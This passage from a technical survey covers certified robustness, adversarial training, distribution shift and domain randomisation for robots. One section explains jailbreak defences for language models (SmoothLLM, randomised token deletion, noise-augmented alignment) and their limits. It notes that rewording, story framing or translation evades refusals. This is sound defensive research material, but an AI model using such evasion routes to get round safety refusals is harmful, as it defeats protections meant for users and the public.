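Smoothing limits the overall length of a change, whereas most of the attacks described so far limit the change to each pixel value. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the length of the change is

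$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

To certify that radius with σ = 0.5, the base classifier must give the same answer on all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies. Doubling σ to 1 lowers the requirement to about 96% of copies, but the noise then has a standard deviation equal to the full range from black to white, which hides most of a 32-by-32 picture.

In *d* dimensions, the radius needed to cover a fixed limit on the change to each pixel value grows with $\sqrt{d}$. A radius of 0.64 covers changes of about 2.9/255 per value on CIFAR-10, but only 0.4/255 on an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, which is less than one brightness step. Covering the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 takes a radius of 1.74. This is demanding to prove because smoothing has to cover every change up to that length, and nearly all of them exceed 8/255 somewhere.

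Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures can withstand more noise. If a picture has twice the width and height, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so σ can double. Since $\sqrt{d}$ also doubles, the larger σ keeps the guarantee per pixel from shrinking but does not improve it.

### Certificates for language models

Text has no brightness values, so researchers must choose another kind of perturbation set. One option is to bound changes to *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model. The 2026 competition included 1,080 such problems, based on medical questions and on questions about whether a chatbot is human. The designers reworded each original sentence in several ways and took the smallest box containing the resulting embeddings. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But the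 networks have only about 4,000 parameters each and just sort embeddings into two classes. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the embeddings, or rewordings whose embeddings fall outside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that the next word predicted by a whole language model, GPT-2 (124 million parameters), stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. The method estimates how much the output can change and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With embedding changes limited to 0.002, it verified 54% of samples using a factor of 1.5. Some of those results were wrong, so the researchers raised the factor to 2. The method then verified 40% of samples, with no known errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Because the researchers chose the factor by testing, the result is closer to a searched claim than to a proof.

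Other researchers adapt smoothing to prompts. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. If each copy independently has a probability *a* of not producing a jailbreak, the chance that at least half of *N* copies are safe is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, a^t (1-a)^{N-t}$$

With *a* = 0.8 and ten copies, that is 99.4%. However, *a* is hard to know. The original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, and that attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change. Its replacement guarantee uses failure rates measured on known attacks, so it does not cover a new attack that tolerates more changes.

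Randomly deleting words gives a firmer guarantee. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and each copy keeps ten at random. If an attacker has replaced five tokens, 58% of copies contain none of them and are the same as copies of the original prompt, so the attack can affect at most 42%. If the model refused 95% of copies of the original harmful request, it still refuses at least 53% of copies of the altered one. With six replaced tokens, the method can no longer guarantee that the model refuses most copies.

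A model can hardly understand a prompt from a tenth of its words. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore protected the fixed parts of the prompt from deletion and trained the model to cope with gaps. On Llama-3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a test result against particular attacks, and the proof covers only a limited number of changed tokens.

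Such limits are small. For text that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports average certified radii of 6.57 and 6.41 tokens for two kinds of smoothing, and 5.26 characters for SmoothLLM. The limits cannot grow indefinitely, because a few edits can change what a request means and how a model should respond. For example, changing one word turns "How do I defuse a bomb?" into "How do I build a bomb?"

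These perturbation sets leave out most of what people do to get around a model's refusals, such as rewriting the request from scratch, hiding it in a story or translating it. They also leave out conversations, which *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to cover by combining bounds for separate turns.

### How far a certificate reaches

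A user can run the verifier on an image from outside the test set, but without a correct label this only shows that the model gives the same answer for all nearby images. If an attacker has already altered the image, that answer may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes adversarial images that receive certificates for the wrong class from smoothed classifiers.

Proofs can cover more than single examples when a system has only a few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the properties cover whole ranges of these numbers. Another set of problems in the 2026 competition involves small control systems with two to six inputs, where a safety property must hold in every state within fixed bounds. α,β-CROWN proved the property for six of the 12 networks and found counterexamples for the other six.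 Proofs of this kind are not possible for images, because nobody can define the set of all pictures of a cat.

Someone also has to choose the set around each example and assume that the correct answer is the same throughout it. Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images within 8/255 of the originals that people no longer thought matched their labels. A certificate for such an image would guarantee an answer that most people consider wrong.

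The set need not consist of small changes to pixels. In one group of competition problems, a generative model slants handwritten digits, and α,β-CROWN proved the classifier correct for all the slants in the set in 64 of 72 cases. But those proofs are about slants as the generative model draws them. Another group concerns a robot's camera that moves slightly, and there some of the moves are only a hundredth of a millimetre. None of these certificates covers a new hospital or a snowy road. (Other kinds of proof limit the average loss over all distributions close to the training data, or the loss of performance when a robot leaves its simulator.)

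Supporters of certified defences accept that the proofs are narrow, but argue that within its scope a proof ends what Cohen and colleagues call the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. Stronger attacks have repeatedly overturned robustness claims based on search, and may yet lower the 73.71% robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained network, but no attack within the 8/255 limit can bring the certified network below 32.24%. At present, the uncertified network would have to lose more than half of its measured robustness before the certified one was the better choice, even if every input were attacked.

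## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

A robustness certificate covers only the set of perturbations it was computed for. Adversarial training changes how a network responds to every input, so it might also help against changes that weren't in the training. How much it helps depends mainly on how much the new changes overlap with those used in training. A network trained on small changes to every pixel usually withstands somewhat larger ones, but a rotation or an unfamiliar background can still cause errors.

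### Training on several perturbation sets

An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value, whereas an ℓ1 limit caps only the sum of all the changes, so an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in some problems no classifier can resist both kinds of attack.

Their proof uses the classification problem from Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 100 weak ones that average 0.3 times the label. As before, an ℓ∞ attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.6 reverses only the weak ones. An ℓ1 attacker whose shifts can total 2 can move the strong feature from −1 to +1, but spreading that total over the weak features would shift each by only 0.02.

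An input from the +1 class after the ℓ∞ attack looks the same as an input from the −1 class after the ℓ1 attack. In both, the strong feature is +1 with 95% probability and the weak features average −0.3. Because the labels differ, an answer that is right for one input is wrong for the other, so every classifier has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over both attacks.

Training against one kind of attack can leave a network vulnerable to another. Tramèr and Boneh tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with two attacks. The ℓ∞ attack could change every pixel value by up to 4/255 of the full range. The ℓ1 attack could make changes totalling 2000/255, enough to take almost eight pixel values from black to full brightness. A network trained only on the ℓ∞ attack classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose either attack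 for each image. Training on whichever attack produced the higher loss for each image raised the second figure to 61.1%. A network trained only on the ℓ1 attack scored 66.2% under that attack, so a single network could not have been expected to exceed 66.2% against both.

Training on two kinds of attack does not fully protect a network against a mixture of them. One network was trained on ℓ∞ pixel changes and on rotations of up to 30 degrees with small sideways shifts. It scored 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one kind, and 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes.

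Networks trained against three kinds of pixel attack at once classified only about half of handwritten digits correctly under attack. Adversarial training had made their first layer ignore pixel values below the ℓ∞ limit, which removes small changes to the black background but also makes the gradient zero there. This gradient masking prevented PGD from finding the few larger changes that an ℓ1 attacker can make, but attacks that use no gradients found them.

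The computation needed to run every attack on each training image grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes sampling from the attacks instead.

### Attacks that training did not include

Engineers cannot list every attack in advance. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test for ImageNet networks from attacks not usually used in training, four of them new, and found that existing defences gave little robustness to them. OpenAI's summary of the research, *testing robustness*, adds that training against one distortion can reduce robustness to another. The current version of the paper offers nineteen attacks that do not use the standard limits on pixel changes.

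*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger comparison, covering 706 robust networks. Each network was tested on shifted images, which came from other photo collections or had one of 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur or fog. Each was also tested on ordinary test images altered by six attacks not used in its training. Two limit the size of pixel changes differently from the training attack, two limit how different the image looks by a perceptual measure, one changes colours, and one warps the image.

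These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent. "Attacked" is the accuracy under the usual attack at 8/255, and "new attacks" is the average accuracy under the six new attacks.

| Network | Clean | Shifted | Attacked | Shifted and attacked | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, small network | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 27.9 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 26.5 |
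| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.1 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The small PGD-trained network averaged 45.5% accuracy under the two attacks that limit pixel changes and 19.1% under the other four. Across all the networks, robustness to the attack used in training predicted robustness to attacks with other limits on pixel changes well, but on CIFAR-10 it barely predicted robustness to warping. A network trained on warped images, in turn, had 0.1% accuracy under the usual pixel attack.

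Hypersphere embedding, which rescales a network's internal features and weights to a fixed length, did far better under the new attacks than expected from its ordinary robust accuracy. But rescaling can mask gradients, so an adaptive attack would be a better test.

*Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) notes that there is little theory to predict which new attacks a defence will withstand. Penalising large changes in a network's internal features can improve robustness to new attacks but lowers clean accuracy. In tests by Li and colleagues, one such penalty raised average accuracy under new attacks from 27.9% to 31.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.4% to 72.9%.

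### Effective robustness

A model may do well on shifted data simply because it is a better model overall. *Accuracy on the Line* and an earlier study, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), compared models' accuracy on familiar and shifted data. The two studies covered over two hundred models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, according to *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022). When one accuracy is plotted against the other, on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100%, most models lie close to a straight line.

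*Effective robustness* measures how far a model is above that line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives the calculation:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts from a model's accuracy on familiar data. Suppose baseline models with 80% accuracy on familiar photographs usually get 68% on new ones. A model that scores 80% on familiar photographs and 73% on new ones has an effective robustness of five points. A second model that scores 85% and 74% is more accurate on both sets, but its effective robustness is zero if the line predicts 74% for it.

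The 2020 study used this measure to test whether robustness to artificial changes, such as corruptions and attacks, correlates with robustness to natural shifts. The correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.61 across eight comparisons and was negative in three. The study concluded that, in general, robustness to corruptions or attacks does not improve effective robustness under natural shifts.

*Accuracy on the Line* shows that the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data can break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. It also breaks down for CIFAR-10 images with random noise that is independent at each pixel. The correlation was much stronger when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

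### Noise, blur and backgrounds

Li and colleagues note that adversarial training can help with corruptions, citing *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022). PLAT, a method from that paper, classified 80.3% of shifted images correctly, compared with 64.6% for PGD training on a network of the same design. PLAT's accuracy under the usual attack was 0.1%, which suggests that it trained on much smaller changes than 8/255. Training on small changes seems to help with corruptions without the large loss of clean accuracy that comes with training at the usual limit.

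Noise and blur affect both an object and its background. Other shifts change the background but leave the object recognisable, and a network fails if it has learned to use the background as a cue. Researchers call a cue *spurious* if it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training can increase a network's reliance on spurious cues.

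They tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained with ℓ∞ limits and half with ℓ2 limits, which apply to the overall length of a change. Adversarial training had lowered accuracy on ordinary images, so they divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary ones. For corrupted images, this fraction was about the same as in ordinary networks, but it was lower for ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

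A more direct test used objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was lower when the backgrounds came from random classes than when they came from the object's own class. The relative drop was 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet50 and 18.9% for the version trained with the largest ℓ2 limit. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had a larger drop than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did.

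The results differ between norms because each norm sets a different limit on how far an attacker can move a linear model's score. An ℓ2 attacker with limit ε can move the score by up to ε times the length of the weight vector. If the model puts a weight of 1 on the object and none on the background, that length is 1. Splitting the weight equally between the two reduces it to √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. Using the background, a spurious cue, therefore makes the model harder to attack, because the attacker has to divide a fixed perturbation limit between the background and the object.

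An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full limit, so the damage depends on the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 whether or not the model uses the background, so using it doesn't reduce the damage unless the background varies on a larger scale. If the background's values are three times as large, the model can get the same signal from it with a third of the weight. The background's weight then falls from 0.5 to 0.17, and the sum falls to 0.67. Methods that give more weight to rare groups, such as land birds photographed over water, address reliance on the background more directly.

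### When perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious cue

Adversarial perturbations can also have the opposite effect. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied a model with a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two features. In the simplest version,

$$z_1 = y\,\mu_1 + \text{noise} \qquad z_2 = a\,\mu_2 + \text{noise} \qquad \Pr(a = y) = \zeta$$

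The core feature $z_1$ always depends on the label, while the spurious feature $z_2$ agrees with the label only with probability ζ. A larger μ makes a feature easier to use by moving the two groups further apart relative to the noise. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier, shifted each training example in the direction that most harmed this classifier's predictions, and fitted a second classifier to the shifted data. They compared the two classifiers on test data where ζ was one half, which made the spurious feature useless.

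| Training data | Effect of ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|
| Moderate spurious correlation | Often improve accuracy on the balanced test data |
| Strong correlation, core feature easier to use | Can improve it |
| Strong correlation, spurious feature easier to use | Can reduce it |

ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement, and could also reduce accuracy when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to use.

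A rough calculation shows why the strength of the correlation matters. Suppose μ₁ is 1, μ₂ is 2 and the attacker shifts both features by 0.3 against the label. The core feature's average signal drops from 1 to 0.7, a loss of 30%. The spurious feature's average signal is (2ζ − 1)μ₂. At ζ = 0.6 it drops from 0.4 to 0.1, a loss of 75%, so the second classifier should rely on it less. At ζ = 0.95 it drops from 1.8 to 1.5, a loss of only 17%, so the spurious feature becomes more useful relative to the core feature.

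Wang and colleagues got similar results when they updated the attack at every training step, but all their experiments used artificial data with two features. In photographs, nobody can easily measure how separable the object and background are, so engineers can't use the theory to predict whether adversarial training will help.

### Robustness to attack on shifted data

A network may also keep much of its clean accuracy on new data but lose its robustness to attack. Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell across the data shifts by an average of 18 percentage points for their CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255 and 27 points for their ImageNet networks. Fog lowered the CIFAR-10 networks' robust accuracy by 30 points. Random noise lowered it by only nine points on average, but by 46 points for one training method.

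The best network in the table fell from 70.7% to 44.4% robust accuracy. Li and colleagues see diminishing returns because more robust networks lose more percentage points, but these networks do not lose a larger share of their robust accuracy. The best network kept 63% of its robust accuracy, while a weaker one that fell from 43.3% to 25.3% kept 58%. Progress on the standard test does carry over, but only partly.

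For most data shifts, a network's robust accuracy on shifted images rises linearly with its robust accuracy on ordinary ones. If that trend continued, a network with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary test images would reach 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. These figures are limits only if future methods follow the same trend, and they are extrapolated well beyond the networks that Li and colleagues could test.

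Adversarial training can even make attacks more successful on new data. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors of manipulated faces on one data set and attacked them on that set and on another. A fifth of the training images were adversarial, with changes of up to 9/255. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over the five detectors and three attacks. FPBA is an attack that alters an image's frequencies as well as its pixels.

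| Attacks used in training | Same data set | Other data set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 53.0% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 58.4% |
| Single gradient step | 31.5% | 66.1% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 47.5% |
| All three | 1.1% | 59.1% |

Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to traces that the attacks leave in images from the training set. Yet on unaltered images from the other data set, adversarial training slightly improved the detectors' ability to rank fakes above genuine faces. That measure does not depend on the cut-off for calling an image fake, but the figures in the table do, so a badly placed cut-off, like that of the chest X-ray classifier at its new hospital, could explain part of the rise. The 1.1% also makes the retrained detectors look more robust than they are, because the attack images were made using undefended versions of the detectors, not the retrained ones.

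### Robust networks as a source of attacks

Adversarial training can also help attackers who build their adversarial images against a substitute network. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarially trained networks make better substitutes. They trained 36 network designs on ImageNet, then used small networks of four designs to attack larger networks of eight designs. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images.

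| Substitute | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Adversarial training protected the target networks against attacks built on ordinary substitute networks. But when the substitutes were also adversarially trained, the adversarially trained targets did worse than the ordinary ones, and an attacker who can choose would use such a substitute. The attack limit was 16/255, eight times the limit in training, so the result does not show that these networks fail against attacks within their training limit. The adversarially trained networks were also only 50 to 72% accurate on clean images.

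Awad and colleagues think the attacks transfer because robust networks rely on similar, more meaningful features. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied mostly on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. Moayeri and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, which seems to conflict with this. Their measurements across 20 networks are stronger evidence than a few example images. Both findings could still be right, since a network could rely more on an object's shape and also use the background as a cue.

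### Data augmentation and broader training data

If natural shift is the main concern, simpler methods often work better. Data augmentation alters training images at random, without searching for the worst alteration. *Models Out of Line* (2022) describes a collection of CIFAR-10 networks that gained effective robustness from augmentation and from pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. CARD-Deck, which combines several compressed networks, classified 83.5% of shifted images correctly but had almost no robustness to attack. Its accuracy on shifted images was about three points higher than PLAT's, and over seven points higher than that of the best network in the table with adversarial training at the usual limit of 8/255.

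More varied training data can also help. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and captions from the internet, did unusually well under natural shifts. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites later research that attributed this mainly to the diversity of CLIP's training data. This fits the role of overlap, since a broad enough dataset already contains many conditions that would be new to a model trained on a narrower one. It also makes effective robustness harder to interpret, because a test set may resemble one model's training data more than another's.

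Model size alone seems to matter less. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models lost less accuracy under shift, but their higher ordinary accuracy explained the difference. When the study controlled for ordinary accuracy, size correlated negatively with accuracy under shift in one family of vision transformers.

Li and colleagues found that extra data also helps adversarial training. It raised robust accuracy on shifted images by more than the straight line predicted, and generated images worked about as well as real ones. Combining adversarial training with a method designed for distribution shift was less successful. They tested one such combination, which treated different attacks as different domains, and its robust accuracy on shifted images was 26.2%, four percentage points below plain PGD training.

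## When does training in randomised simulators carry over to the real world?

More varied training data helps image classifiers cope with new conditions, but robots cannot easily collect such data. A robot that learns to walk by reinforcement learning tries actions, receives a reward for good results, and adjusts its behaviour. It may need millions of attempts, many of which end in a fall, so engineers usually train it in a simulator. Training produces a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action from what the robot has observed.

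A policy that works in the simulator can fail immediately on the real machine. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a controller to swing a pendulum upright by driving a cart back and forth. The controller succeeded in a noise-free simulation, but in the laboratory it switched the motor voltage between nearly −10 and +10 volts in less than 0.05 seconds, and the cart slipped and broke a plastic wheel within about two seconds.

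*Domain randomisation* tries to prevent such failures by training the policy in many versions of the simulator:

1. Build a simulator and match it roughly to the real robot.
2. Choose which parameters to vary, such as textures, lighting, mass, friction or the delay before a motor responds.
3. Set a range for each, for instance 80% to 120% of the measured mass.
4. At the start of each episode, meaning one attempt at the task, draw new values from these ranges.
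5. Train a single policy on all the episodes without telling it the values.
6. Run that policy on the robot with no further training.

If ξ stands for the drawn values, ν for their distribution and $V_\xi(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy π can expect in that simulator, training looks for

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[V_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

This is an average over simulators, whereas some other methods choose environments by their difficulty or by regret.

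Xu and Tran's next controller swung the pendulum up in all their laboratory experiments. They had randomised the parameters that mattered most, widened the ranges gradually, and smoothed the signal to the motor, so the success cannot be attributed to randomisation alone. A separate controller that only had to keep the pendulum upright worked in the laboratory without any of these measures.

### Randomising what the robot sees

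The idea dates from at least 1997, when, according to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi proposed completely randomising every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising every aspect that does.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied domain randomisation to deep networks that locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture. Their simulated pictures did not resemble the laboratory. The objects, table, floor and robot had random plain colours, gradients or checks. The number and position of the lights varied, the camera moved within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, and up to ten other objects cluttered the table. The networks' average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real pictures, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones.

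*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) compared networks trained with and without randomisation on estimating a cube's orientation from three cameras. With randomisation, the average error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones. Without it, the average error was 4.0 degrees on simulated images but 128.8 degrees on real ones, about as bad as guessing at random.

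Realistic simulated images still help networks transfer to the real world. Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, trained networks on 30,000 images at each of eight levels of rendering quality. On real images, the error in an object's position across the picture fell from 4.37 cm at the lowest level to 0.53 cm at the highest, and most of that gain came from adding directional lights. Those tests used a known background. In unfamiliar, cluttered scenes, randomising both the textures and the surrounding objects was important.

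Which variations matter depends on the task. In *VLK* (2026), a humanoid robot walks using its own camera. Its success rate was 41% when trained without visual randomisation, 48% with varied camera positions, 87% with varied lighting and 90% with both. These tests took place in a simulator that also varied the lighting and camera, so they show that the policy could handle the kinds of change it had trained on, but are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a real room.

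### From a robot hand to a Rubik's cube

In 2017, Peng and colleagues extended the method from appearance to dynamics, the physical properties that determine how a robot and its surroundings move. OpenAI used both kinds of randomisation in 2018 to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. On average, the real hand reached 18.8 targets in a row, out of a maximum of 50, before it dropped the block or ran out of time.

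That result had taken months of adjusting the ranges by hand, and it did not last. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy again in 2019, after changes to the hand and its surroundings, it averaged only 4.0 targets. They therefore developed *automatic domain randomisation*, which sets the ranges during training:

1. Start with a single simulator that uses values measured on the real robot.
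2. Pick one parameter, fix it at the top or bottom of its current range, and draw the others at random.
3. Once enough such episodes have accumulated, average the policy's score on them.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move that end of the range outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it back.
5. Keep training the policy on the current ranges, and repeat.

The table shows the average number of targets in a row. The automatic results come from policies with successively wider ranges.

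| Ranges | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policies in the first and fourth rows both trained for about 14 days, with the same settings apart from the randomisation ranges. They did almost equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did five times as well on the real hand. This comparison is the best evidence here for wider ranges, because the other automatic policies also differ in training time. Each real-hand figure comes from only ten trials, and the 13.3 has a standard error of 3.6.

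Widening the ranges gradually also saved time. When Akkaya and colleagues used wide ranges from the start, the policy learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed it further.

The robot hand learned to solve a Rubik's cube after the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An ordinary program worked out the sequence of moves, so the hand only had to carry them out. In most of the experiments, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned.

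### Legged and humanoid robots

Domain randomisation is now the most widely used way to transfer a policy from simulation to a robot, according to *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026). Engineers usually randomise parameters that they expect to change or cannot measure exactly. For example, *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) varies ground friction to account for different floors, mass and centre of mass for differences between robots, and motor strength and delay for imperfect motors.

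Some conditions change during an episode. *Push the Limit* (2026), which trains a full-size humanoid to sprint and take sharp corners, gives the simulated robot a random shove every 5 to 10 seconds that changes its horizontal speed by up to 1 metre per second. Half of the training ground is rough, a fifth is wavy and the rest is sloped.

Engineers also adapt the ranges to the robot and to the stage of training. *HuMBLE* (2026) randomised joint friction on the humanoid Atlas R1 because its ankle mechanism tends to stick. The policy first learned a natural style of movement on flat ground, and trained on rough terrain only from the midpoint of that stage of training. *CoRe-MoE* (2026) deliberately keeps its changes to mass and friction small.

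### Why memory matters

A policy with memory can work out which world it is in. Suppose a motor turns a wheel, and the policy earns one point for every clockwise step. It can send the command "plus" or "minus", but in half of the simulators the motor's wires are swapped, so "plus" turns the wheel anticlockwise. A policy that sees only the wheel's current angle has to send the same command at that angle in every simulator, so it cannot keep the wheel turning clockwise in both kinds. A policy with memory can send "plus", compare the angles before and after, and switch if necessary, losing at most one point.

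Akkaya and colleagues gave their policy a memory for this reason. They expected that if the simulators varied too much for the network to memorise a solution for each, it would learn to adapt while running, and they found signs of this in the trained policy. A short memory is common in newer work too. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) trains two humanoid policies. One receives the positions of the robot's body parts in the room and needs no history, while the other receives the last ten steps instead.

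Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, calculated how much a policy with memory can lose. They treat each simulator as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. In a *latent MDP*, chance picks one of *M* such processes at the start of each episode, and the policy is not told which. The *sim-to-real gap* is how much worse the policy does in the real world than the best possible policy there:

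$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^*_{\text{real}} - V_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

The gap can be at most *H*, the number of steps in an episode. The table shows how the gap grows with *H* for the policy that domain randomisation is meant to find.

| Simulators | Gap |
|---|---|
| Finitely many, all clearly different | at most of order $\log^3 H$ |
| Finitely many, some perhaps nearly identical | at most of order $\sqrt{H}$, apart from logarithms |
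| Some states are impossible to leave | can be of order $H$ |

The proof starts by assuming that some policy loses at most *C* in every simulator. Domain randomisation finds the policy with the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most *C*, and its losses over all *M* simulators add up to at most *MC*. Since no loss is negative, its loss in any one simulator is also at most *MC*. If the simulators clearly differ, a policy can keep *C* small by trying the most informative actions to identify the simulator, then acting optimally for the rest of the episode.

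Nearly identical simulators are harder to tell apart, but a policy loses less by confusing them. If the probability of some outcome differs by δ, detecting the difference takes roughly 1/δ² steps. Acting for the wrong simulator loses roughly δ per step, which adds up to about 1/δ before the difference is detected and never more than δ*H* over an episode of *H* steps. The worst case is δ = 1/√*H*, where both amounts equal √*H*. Chen and colleagues prove that no policy can avoid a loss of this order in every case. The average loss per step still shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

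Memory does not help if a mistake is irreversible. In a simple example, one of two doors leads to a pit with no reward and no way out, and two simulators differ in which door it is. A policy can find out only by risking the pit. For any policy, there is at least one simulator in which it falls in at least half the time and loses about *H*/2. The two better results therefore require that the policy can get from any state to any other in at most *D* steps on average.

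The bounds describe how the gap grows better than how large it is. The full bound for finitely many simulators is

$$O\Big(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\Big)$$

If *M* and *D* are both 10 and we ignore the unknown constant, this bound is smaller than the trivial limit of *H* only if an episode lasts more than about 1.7 million steps. The bounds also assume that training finds the best policy for the latent MDP.

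The most important assumption Chen and colleagues make is that the real world behaves exactly like one of the simulators. But real robots have properties for which a simulator may have no parameter. Cha and colleagues mention friction that varies with speed in complicated ways, and gears whose response depends on how they moved before. No range of masses or friction coefficients can reproduce these properties.

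Cha and colleagues point out that every change to a simulator's physics has the same effect as some extra torque, or turning force, at the robot's joints, so they added the torque directly. A small neural network calculates it from the robot's current state, with weights drawn at random for each episode. This exposes the policy to many complicated disturbances that no single parameter could produce. In simulation and on a real 100 kg humanoid, the method made the robot more robust to unfamiliar conditions than earlier methods did. It still depends on the real disturbance resembling those that the random networks produce.

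### When the ranges are too wide

A wider range is more likely to include real conditions, but a policy that has to work everywhere in it can become overcautious. Suppose a robot falls if its speed, in metres per second, exceeds four times the friction coefficient of the floor, and a fall is so damaging that the policy avoids it throughout the range. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.8, the robot could safely run at up to 3.2 metres per second. It runs at 2.8 after training on coefficients from 0.7 to 0.9, but at only 1.2 after training on 0.3 to 1.3. A policy with memory could start slowly, test the grip and then speed up.

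Cha and colleagues note that engineers have to balance how widely a policy works against how well it performs. The theory has a similar trade-off. Friction can take infinitely many values, so the chance of drawing exactly the real one is zero. For this case, Chen and colleagues assume a positive probability of drawing a simulator close enough to reality that the policy performs about equally well in both. Their bound divides by that probability, so it gets worse as the randomisation ranges widen.

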